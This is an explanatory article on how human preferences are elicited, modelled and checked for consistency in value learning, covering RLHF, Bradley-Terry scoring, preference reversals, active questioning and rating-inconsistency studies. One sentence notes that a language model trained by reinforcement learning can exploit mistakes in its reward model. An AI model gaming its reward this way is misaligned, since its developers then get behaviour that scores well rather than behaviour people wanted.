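# Measuring human preferences that change: elicitation, accuracy and encoding for value learning

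## What does it mean to learn a person's preferences?

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to build systems that infer what people want and act on what they infer. It usually works with preferences, which are people's rankings of one option above another. If someone prefers tea to coffee, an observer can record a choice, such as picking up the tea, or an answer, such as saying "tea, please", but can't observe the preference itself. Every method of value learning therefore infers preferences from what people do and say. Elicitation is any procedure for drawing out this evidence, whether by comparisons, ratings, interviews or watching how people behave.

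Engineers learn preferences from people because, for many tasks, they cannot write down what a good result is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train language models, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. Unlike "Who is the president of the United States?", the question of which poem is better has no correct answer. People can still compare the poems, and they find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one themselves.

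### One judgement, from the person to the model

Another pair of answers in Lambert's book will serve as a running example. A chatbot user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. In one answer, the chatbot bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. In the other, it first offers sympathy, then suggests a single quick run-through and one or two points for the audience to remember, and tells the user to rest. Suppose a labeller, whom a company pays to judge such answers, marks the warmer one as better.

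Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this mark to change the chatbot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples.

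For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training raises the number for the answer the labeller ranked higher and lowers it for the other. In the final stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, adjusted the language model to write higher-scoring answers. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model limited how much the language model could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

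So the mark on the presentation answers affects the chatbot only indirectly. It slightly changes the reward model, which then grades thousands of answers that the labeller never saw. If the mark was a mistake, it can make those grades less accurate.

The method worked very well by its own test. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time, and they even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. It is less clear whose preferences the model had learned. Ouyang and colleagues describe the target as the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in any broad sense. The labellers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Their instructions also put helpfulness to the user first during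 training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller's choice between two answers is therefore evidence about a mixture of her own taste, her guess about what a stranger wanted, and her employer's instructions.

### Where people still do the comparing

Since InstructGPT, human comparisons have become one training signal among several. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the answer and reward the model when it is right. But *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that many realistic language tasks have no reliable checker, and that developers therefore keep returning to human feedback. Developers often combine the two. The last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences.

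Developers also use language models to judge answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle, and training then treats that choice as if a person had made it. Developers do this mostly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent. Models have largely replaced people in writing example answers, but less so in comparing answers. Academic studies find that models' judgements work about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and NVIDIA has trained several recent models on a mix of human and model judgements.

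Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their training relies on human feedback. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says most providers depend heavily on RLHF and notes how little they disclose. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) stresses how far training has moved beyond human feedback alone, but still gives that feedback "a central role". The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance. Even when a model makes the comparison, some human judgement remains, because a person still has to write the principle the model applies.

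### What the score stands for

The idea of representing preferences as numbers is much older than machine learning. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists in the 1930s tried to remove psychology from these numbers, but still took preferences to be real mental evaluations and not just after-the-fact descriptions of behaviour. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed that numbers on an interval scale can represent a person's rankings if those rankings satisfy certain conditions (for instance, that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C). On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the differences between numbers are meaningful but the position of zero is a convention.

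*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how AI research adopted this framework along with revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) contrasts revealed preferences with ideal ones, which people would have if they were rational and well informed. RLHF works with revealed preferences. It also conflates utility functions with reward models. A utility function belongs, at least in theory, to a person, whereas a reward model is an estimate that engineers fit to many people's judgments and then use as a target.

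The bridge between marks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers. The probability that a judge picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If the warm answer scores 1.4 and the blunt one 0.3, the difference is 1.1. The formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 1/1.33 ≈ 0.75, so it predicts that the judge picks the warm answer 75% of the time. Scores of 6.4 and 5.3 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

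In training, engineers run the formula in reverse. They know the picks and want the scores. For every comparison the reward model incurs a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that it had assigned to the labeller's actual pick, and training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty small. Imagine 100 verdicts on the presentation pair, 75 of them for the warm answer. With a difference of 0 between the scores, the average penalty is 0.69. With a difference of 3 it is 0.80, which is worse, since a difference of 3 amounts to 95% confidence and the 25 contrary verdicts then cost a great deal. The minimum, 0.56, lies at 1.1. (Real data sets seldom contain 100 verdicts on one pair. The reward model is a neural network that pools what it picks up from similar pairs.)

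Those 75 verdicts could come from one labeller who leans towards warmth but wavers, or from a crowd in which three people in four always want warmth and the fourth never does. They could also come from a single labeller who picked the warm answer 75 times running, changed her mind, and picked the blunt one 25 times. The average penalty takes no account of who gave a verdict or when, so all three cases produce the same difference of 1.1.

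A related ambiguity arises in Boltzmann rationality, a more general formula that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. It multiplies utilities by a factor β, which runs from 0 for someone who chooses at random to infinity for someone who always takes the best option. Bradley-Terry is the case with two options and β set to 1. A person with a utility difference of 2.2 between two options and a β of 0.5 makes the same choices, on average, as a person with a difference of 1.1 and a β of 1, so their choices between those options cannot show which person has the stronger preference.

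### Measuring something that may move

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of something unchanged give the same result. A bathroom scale that reads 70.2, 70.1 and 70.2 kilograms when a man steps on it three times within a minute is highly reliable. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A scale that always reads three kilograms too high is perfectly reliable but gives the wrong weight every time. Averaging more readings helps with poor reliability but doesn't correct a constant error.

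Reliability means that the labeller picks the same answer if she sees the presentation pair again and still wants the same thing. Validity means that her pick reflects the preference the developers want to measure. If she picks the warm answer only because it is longer, she may do so every time, which would make the measurement reliable but invalid. Lambert lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases in such data. His rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while judgements from models are the reverse. This fits the two terms fairly well, because noise lowers reliability and bias lowers validity.

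Agreement between people is easy to confuse with reliability, which is how consistently one person repeats her own judgments. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That figure compares different people at roughly the same time, so it doesn't measure how often any one of them would repeat her own ranking a month later. Two labellers with stable but opposite tastes would never agree, even if each were perfectly reliable.

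Now suppose the scale shows 70 kilograms in March and 72 in June. Either the man has gained weight or the scale has gone wrong. Similarly, suppose the labeller picks the warm answer in March and the blunt one in June. This is a response change, which means a different answer to the same question at a later time, whatever the cause. A preference change is a change in what she wants, such as coming to value brevity. That may be why her answer changed, but she may instead have pressed the wrong button at the end of a long shift or seen the answers in the opposite order. She may also have read that one rehearsal is useless, in which case she still wants advice that works but has revised her belief about which answer contains it.

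A person's preference can also change while her response stays the same. Her taste for warmth could fade until the difference between the scores drops from 2.2 to 1.1. She would then pick the warm answer three times in four, down from nine times in ten, so a single question in June would most likely get the same reply as in March.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

Reading a labeller's marks as her preferences requires three assumptions.

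One view is that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. On this view, a labeller comparing two answers already ranks warmth above bluntness, and her choice reveals that ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold instead that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. Lambert mentions behavioural economists who go further and doubt that preferences exist at all, except as a researcher's shorthand for habits, norms and obligations. The pipeline gives the labeller a button for each answer but no way to record that she has no view, so she will press one even when she has none.

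The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a labeller's choices report their preferences, though not perfectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the formula can model a noisy or unreliable labeller. But it assumes that errors depend only on the difference between the responses' scores. It leaves out the wording of the question, the layout of the screen and the labeller's fatigue, although studies find that such things affect how people answer. Researchers also disagree about what a sincere choice expresses. The usual reading is that the labeller picks the response with the higher reward. Kim and colleagues argue that people compare what they see with what might have been, so a choice shows which response falls less short of the alternatives.

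**Reward modelling assumes that preferences stay the same.** Early reinforcement learning, like the control engineering it drew on, assumed that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences, in Lambert's words, "constantly drift", possibly even within one labelling session, though the training procedure treats the examples in a session as independent. A finished reward model keeps giving the presentation answers the scores it learned, even if the labellers' preferences have since changed. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, but they propose this to keep up with changes in the model's answers. The new data would capture changes in the labellers only by accident.

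The first assumption bears on the third. If the labeller made up one ranking on the spot in March and a different one in June, no preference has changed, because she had none to begin with.

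## How can people be asked what they prefer?

The labeller in the running example has two buttons, one for each answer. A researcher could also find out how she ranks the answers by having her score each one out of seven, name a price for it, rewrite it, or explain what a panicking speaker needs to hear. Each method produces a different kind of record, and inferring a preference from it requires a different assumption.

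### Eight formats

| Format | What the record holds | What a researcher must assume | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Her pick from two options | She has a ranking and usually picks the option she ranks higher | Little per answer, but a good estimate takes many answers |
| Rating | A number for one option | Higher numbers mean higher rank, and she uses the scale the same way throughout | Little per answer, but she has to hold a standard in mind |
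| Ranking | An order over several options | She weighed the middle of the list as carefully as the ends | More with every option on the list |
| Pricing | The most she would pay, or the least she would accept | She can turn worth into money and isn't bargaining | An unfamiliar task that takes explaining |
| Demonstration | What she does or writes herself | She did the best thing open to her | Skill, time and effort |
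| Correction | The change she makes to what the system did | Her version beats the original and the other changes she could have made | Watching the system and stepping in |
| Written instruction | A sentence or more | The system can tell which behaviour fits her words | A few words, plus the trouble of being clear |
| Interview about reasons | Her account of what matters and why | Her account matches what drives her choices | The most time and reflection |

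Comparing two answers takes a labeller little effort, but her choice shows only which one she prefers, not how strongly. A ranking of nine answers, as in the InstructGPT data, contains 36 comparisons. These aren't independent, because putting one answer in the wrong place can make up to eight of them wrong.

Ratings and prices record how strongly people prefer one option to another as well as which they prefer, but people must use the scale consistently. If a labeller gives sixes in the morning and fours after lunch to answers she likes equally well, her use of the scale has changed, but her preferences may not have. Demonstrations don't need a scale, but people can't always do what they would like to see done. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) note in *Asking Easy Questions* that people often struggle to demonstrate a task on a robot with many joints.

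Interviews can bring out something that a button press leaves out. If the labeller explains that frightened people can't take in advice until they have calmed down, a researcher can guess that she would pick the blunt answer for a calm user. (How a system could store such a reason is a separate problem.)

The wording of a question also determines what the answer is evidence of. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a labeller might have. A labeller who is asked which output best fits company policy stands in for the designers. If she is asked what most people would find offensive, she gives evidence about other people's views. If she is asked whether the system should be able to produce an output at all, and the designers treat her answer as binding, she shares in the decision. The first two questions don't ask for her own preference, so a reward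 model trained on the answers as if they were her preferences has the wrong target.

### One formula for all of them

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to read all these records with the same mathematics. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody showed her the options. To use the framework, an engineer has to specify two things. One is the choice set C, meaning everything the person could have done instead. The other is a grounding, ψ, which translates each option into behaviour of the system, because only behaviour has a reward. If r is the reward the person has in mind, then the probability that she makes the choice c is

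P(c) = e^(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The factor β is the one from Boltzmann rationality, so a higher value means that she takes the best option more reliably.

Suppose a woman can steer a household robot around a rug, along its edge or straight across it, and that these paths have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1, the formula gives the paths probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With β at 3, the probability that she steers around the rug rises to 95%. To learn from her choice, a system starts with a range of possible rewards and shifts its belief towards those that make the choice likely.

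For a comparison, C contains the two options on the screen, and the grounding leaves them unchanged. With β at 1, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Someone who switches a robot off chose between pressing the button and leaving it alone. The grounding maps pressing it to what the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone to whatever the robot was about to do. The system can then treat the button press as a comparison between those two courses of action. For a physical correction, the grounding gives the robot's original path, bent smoothly through the point to which the person pushed its arm.

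The choice set also affects how a system should interpret an instruction. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but if the person had wanted it to stand still, she would have said so. A system can infer this by considering what else she could have said. Punishment is also relative. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did compared with their expectations, so the researchers interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected.

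The framework makes it simple to combine formats. If each response depends only on the reward and not on the other responses, the system multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each format. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the framework to describe six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the formula to demonstrations, comparisons and switching the system off. Ratings are harder to fit into the framework. A two and a six for the same answer both refer to that answer, so the formula alone would make them equally likely. Engineers have to add a rule that links the numbers to rewards.

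A bigger weakness, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the engineer has to guess any choice set that nobody recorded. A labeller might write a clumsy example answer because she can't think of a better one. If the engineer assumes she could have written anything, the system will infer that she likes clumsy answers.

### When choosing and pricing disagree

The formula also assumes that a person has the same r in every format. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) had reported evidence against this almost fifty years earlier, using pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average of $3.94.

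In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had picked the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had done so. The opposite mismatch, picking the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

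Careless mistakes alone can't explain the students' mismatched answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested that explanation by assuming that each student has one true preference per pair and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let p be the probability that the true preference is for the safe bet. To fit the data, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, which is impossible because that product is never larger than 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, and mistakes would then produce both kinds of mismatch equally often. In the data, 42.5% of the responses combined choosing the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% combined choosing the long shot with a higher price for the safe bet.

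The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and three rounds of choosing and pricing. Six of them priced the long shot higher every time they had picked the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic published, one student picked a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 on all three occasions. He then asked 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot, and 400 each time for the safe bet. His choices and prices were both fairly reliable measurements, in the last section's sense, but they can't both be valid because they rank the bets in opposite orders.

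Someone with this pattern of answers can be made to lose points. An experimenter could sell this student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet that he says he likes better, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would again hold no bet, but he would have 150 fewer points. After the experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic put this argument, called a money pump, to students who were reluctant to change their answers. Of the eleven students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change their answers. The interviews made the answers more consistent, but it is hard to say whether they revealed the students' existing preferences or created new ones.

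### Slovic's explanation

Slovic returned to these results in the 1990s in *The Construction of Preference*, which recounts how economists tried to eliminate the reversals. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, including that people might act oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Researchers eventually eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and were harshly penalised for inconsistency. People may therefore be able to learn to give consistent answers, but few labelling jobs resemble those markets.

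To find the cause, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. In the other 90%, people's prices conflicted with their choices, most often because they had priced the long shot too high. For instance, someone might ask $7 for it but then choose $6 in cash over the bet.

Slovic's explanation has two parts. One is compatibility, the idea that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. The price and the prize are both in dollars, so people start from the $16 and don't adjust it downwards enough for the poor odds. If this is right, the effect should shrink when the prizes aren't money, and reversals did fall from 41% to 24% with prizes such as a week of free cinema or a dinner for two.

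The other part is prominence, the tendency to rely on the most important feature when choosing, partly because it gives people a reason they can defend. In one study, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that was cheaper per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

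Slovic concludes that when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people build their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling preferences they already had. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. Slovic quotes a description of survey designers working on such matters "as architects", meaning that they help build the preferences they measure.

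Lichtenstein and Slovic made the two bets in each pair almost equal in value, which made the test hard because a small influence can change a close decision. But most of the students didn't find the decisions close. On a four-step scale of how strongly they preferred their chosen bet, 65% never used the lowest step, and their ratings were just as high for the pairs they later reversed. It seems unlikely that someone's ranking of tea and coffee would reverse like this. Choosing between two pieces of advice for a stranger, which differ in warmth, length and content, seems closer to the kind of decision Slovic has in mind.

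This is a problem for reward-rational choice. The factor β affects how often a person picks the better option, but not which option is better, so no value of β can make the same r produce both the students' choices and their prices. A system that multiplied the two kinds of evidence together would infer something between the two rankings, and might assign high confidence to a compromise that the person never expressed in either format.

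### Choosing the next question

Learning what someone wants can take many comparisons. Active elicitation reduces the number by using earlier answers to choose the next question that should be most informative.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the labeller cares mainly about warmth or mainly about brevity. The presentation pair separates these hypotheses well. If she cares about warmth, she picks the warm answer 90% of the time, and if she cares about brevity, only 10% of the time. The usual measure of what her pick will teach is information gain:

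information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty if the researcher knew which hypothesis was true

If one of two possible answers has probability p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before the labeller answers, the researcher gives the warm answer a probability of 50%, the average of 90% and 10%, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis, one answer would have a probability of 90% and the other 10%, so the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits, which is 0.53 bits lower.

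With a pair that separates the hypotheses less well, where the two probabilities are 70% and 30%, the uncertainty about her answer is again 1 bit beforehand, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the researcher knew which hypothesis was true. Her answer therefore gives 0.12 bits of information, less than a quarter as much as on the good pair. After one warm pick on the good pair, the researcher can be 90% sure that she cares about warmth. Reaching that confidence with pairs like the weak one would take three warm picks in a row.

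The same calculation can decide between formats. Jeon and colleagues had a simulated robot choose the type of feedback expected to provide the most information. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot had almost no information, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines the two formats and includes a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues had derived such a rule a year earlier. It assigns each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, and ends the questioning once the best remaining question's penalty outweighs the value of its information.

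### Questions that people answer badly

A system that asks the questions whose answers it is least sure of can easily pick ones that people can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half would rule out the most possibilities, so the robot asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Nobody can tell these speeds apart, so the answer is close to random.

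Volume removal, a popular method when Bıyık and colleagues studied it, picks the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses about what a person prefers. They proved that a choice between two identical options gets the highest possible score under this method, although the answer teaches nothing. Information gain avoids this by taking the uncertainty about which answer the person will give and subtracting the person's own uncertainty about which option to choose. For two identical options, both are 1 bit, so the question scores 0. In tests that included people working with a real robot, users found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. The team also gave people an "About Equal" button so that they didn't have to invent an answer.

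But the subtraction only works if the system knows how uncertain the person is, and it usually estimates that with the same formula it uses to interpret her choices. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when that estimate is wrong. It draws on a study in which people decided which of two patients should get a kidney and were less consistent on the comparisons they found harder. A system that seeks out close cases will ask people to make those harder comparisons.

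Keswani and colleagues then simulated people who weigh several features of each patient, and compared active elicitation with random questions. How much active elicitation helped depended on why the simulated people's answers were inconsistent. If they had fixed weights and made random slips, mostly on close calls, choosing questions by information gain still revealed their preferences faster than asking random ones, even with a lot of noise. If their weights varied from one question to the next, active elicitation had almost no advantage. It also lost most of its advantage when the system's model of how people decide was wrong, for example when they used features that the system couldn't observe.

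The simulations also included people who change their minds partway through. With five features and a complete change of weights, the information-gain method was again outperforming random questions within about 20 further comparisons. With ten features, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it was still choosing questions to suit the old weights. The simulated people mostly followed a simple formula, so the exact figures don't apply to real people, but the mechanism probably does. Active elicitation uses early answers to choose later questions, so its performance drops more than that of random questioning when those answers stop being true.

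### Language models as interviewers

All these methods choose from questions that someone has written or that a program can generate from a template. A language model can write new questions and interpret free-form replies, which makes something like an interview possible at scale. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced this approach as GATE and reported that it was sometimes more accurate and less effort for people than the alternatives, which included active elicitation with fixed formats. At that stage, the model had little more than a prompt to guide it.

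Later systems also calculate information gain. In *BED-LLM* (2025), a language model uses this calculation to choose questions about a user's taste in films, and it makes better recommendations than a model that chooses questions without it. However, the 200 users were written profiles, each acted out by another language model, and a language model also rated how well the recommendations fitted each profile. Because each profile's tastes were set before the questioning began, the test can't show how well the method works for people who figure out what they like as they answer.

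Newer work adjusts the calculation for the difficulties of questioning real people. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026), which estimates the preferences of a group, weights the information in each question by the chance that people answer it. In a simple version that multiplies the two, a 0.53-bit question that only one person in five answers is worth about 0.11 bits, slightly less than the 0.12-bit question that everyone answers. *GUIDE* (2026) compares several types of question by information gain. It reports that always choosing the question with the largest expected gain can favour types whose gains seldom materialise, and that a single very informative answer can make the system so confident that it learns less from the next ones.

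Some of these systems also let people say they don't mind. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a language model instructed to ask one easy question at a time, such as how much detail the user wants on a scale from 1 to 5. The model must leave out of the profile anything on which the user has no strong preference.

*VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much they reveal about a person's answers to other questions, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal only a small fraction of what the first one did. This is efficient, and developers can check its predictions. But the check works best for consistency within one format. The student with the roulette bets would have passed it easily, because his first price for each bet predicted which bet he would price higher the next two times. The same prices would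 have wrongly predicted which bet he wanted to play.

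## How accurate are the answers?

The student with the roulette bets showed that steady answers aren't necessarily accurate. An accurate answer has to match something, and it isn't obvious what an answer about preferences should match.

### Accurate by whose standard?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for a labeller, each with its own standard of accuracy. Suppose a labeller marks the warm answer to the panicking speaker as better. If her job is to extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, her mark is right when they would have made the same one. They can check by marking a sample themselves, and where they disagree with her, they have no reason to keep her mark. According to Coyne, InstructGPT fits this description best. When OpenAI chose its labellers, it used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers.

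If a labeller is giving evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, her label is right when it matches the fact. Agreement between labellers is then a good sign, because people who independently reach the same verdict are probably responding to the same thing. But if labellers are giving evidence about a community's opinions, and 30% of that community finds a joke offensive, a unanimous panel has missed the disagreement. Coyne therefore advises designers who want to know a community's views not to validate labels by agreement between labellers or by comparison with the designers' own labels. He gives the same advice for labellers who represent the public and whose choice settles the matter, because there is no independent answer for their choice to match.

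Many instructions do not tell labellers what role to answer in. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not say whether the company, the labeller or the public decides what counts as harmless. Two labellers who want the same things could disagree because they read the instruction differently. Coyne suspects this partly explains why agreement between labellers is often low.

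When a labeller reports her own preference, no one else knows the right answer, so researchers can only compare her answer with other things she says and does. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many answers in RLHF data aren't preferences. They propose four tests that a settled preference should pass: showing the person the same item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and checking whether her answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

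Passing these tests doesn't make an answer valid. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Both could answer consistently for years, and the reward model would average two different qualities as if they were one. Someone would have to interview the labellers, or compare how different groups respond to the same items, to discover this.

### Answering without a view

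In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, people asked months apart were answering almost at random. Such answers are called non-attitudes, because the person has no preference on the matter but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically shift the distribution of answers. Non-attitudes also fail to predict what people do and don't fit with the same person's views on related questions. Even well-informed people have them on questions they haven't considered before.

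A labeller who has no preference between two options will repeat her answer half the time by chance. We can't tell from a single answer whether a labeller has a strong preference or none.

Constructed preferences, such as those behind the last section's reversals between choices and prices, reveal more about what people value. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than when they read about a "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases give the same information. Their choices aren't random, because survival and death both matter to them and the wording affects which they think about. The political scientist John Zaller similarly described people as holding a mixture of considerations on an issue and answering from whichever happen to come to mind. The labeller may favour the warm reply to the speaker if she has just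 spent an hour checking answers for kindness, but the blunt one if she has been checking for wasted words. Each choice reflects something she cares about, but neither reliably predicts what she would pick in other circumstances.

Ghafouri and colleagues are worried about judgements on values, harm and politics, where developers most want to know what people think. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts can reasonably be treated as having a weak preference for A.

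### Contradictions in two data sets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two data sets for people who contradicted themselves, to see how common the problem is. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Most RLHF data would have been useless because labellers rarely see the same item twice. The team looked for pairs of closely similar prompts rated by the same person, using a language model that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

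In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. A few careless raters can't account for this, because the median person was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The percentages are hard to interpret, though. The fifteen-point threshold is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. On a bell curve, about a third of values lie more than one standard deviation from the average, so this threshold will flag many pairs even if the scores show only ordinary variation. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same reply. In the other 71, the texts differed, mostly in the reply, and the person may simply have liked one reply better. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It rose to about 55% in a robustness check on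 a much wider pool of nearly 44,000 pairs.

The PluriHarms result is based on only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of them to be the same request in different words, so these three test framing. On these, 70.8% of people's ratings stayed within 15 points, while 16.7% moved by more than 30. Large changes were less common for questions about where Goldman Sachs executives went to university (5%) than for requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24.2%), where one person rated one version 100 and the other 0.

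It is debatable whether the two reactor requests are the same. People rated the one that mentions ignoring alarms about 15 points more harmful, on average, than the one that mentions maximising power output. Someone who pictured a saboteur in the first case and a reckless engineer in the second would be judging the requests by what their wording suggests, which is reasonable.

### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

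For a stricter test, the team kept only the PRISM pairs in which one person had scored the same reply, by the same model to the same prompt, twice. That left 44 pairs with scores 15 to 90 points apart, which they sorted into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An ordinary reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
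| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The team picked these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the table excludes people who gave the same reply the same score twice. The 57% is therefore the share of these contradictions, not of all answers, that are non-attitudes.

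The sorting was also a matter of judgement. The researchers coded each case on five features, including whether anybody could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content, and then made an overall call. They labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that their categories capture something real, but the result partly follows from their method, since generic content counted towards the label. The person who scored the greeting might also have had a stable view of it but used the scale inconsistently, meaning "nothing special" by 50 and "nothing wrong with it" by 100.

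A rater may also answer inconsistently because she wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reject this as a full explanation because the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with wording and content. The first reason is good, but the second is weaker because attention also varies with content, and a chatbot's greeting is easy to skim. For a developer, the distinction between inattention and indifference may not matter much for greetings, since either makes the score uninformative. It matters more for the reactor requests, where a rater who skimmed might give a stable answer if she read more slowly.

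### Which harm verdicts change

In the paper, leaving out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The team used another measure of inconsistency here, which doesn't involve repeated items. They had language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they then divided the variation in the person's ratings by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rates prompts on that theme similarly.

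People with ratios below the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people with ratios above it. Leaving out the high-ratio raters therefore raises the ratings, which moves some requests from harmless to harmful, across the cutoff of 50.

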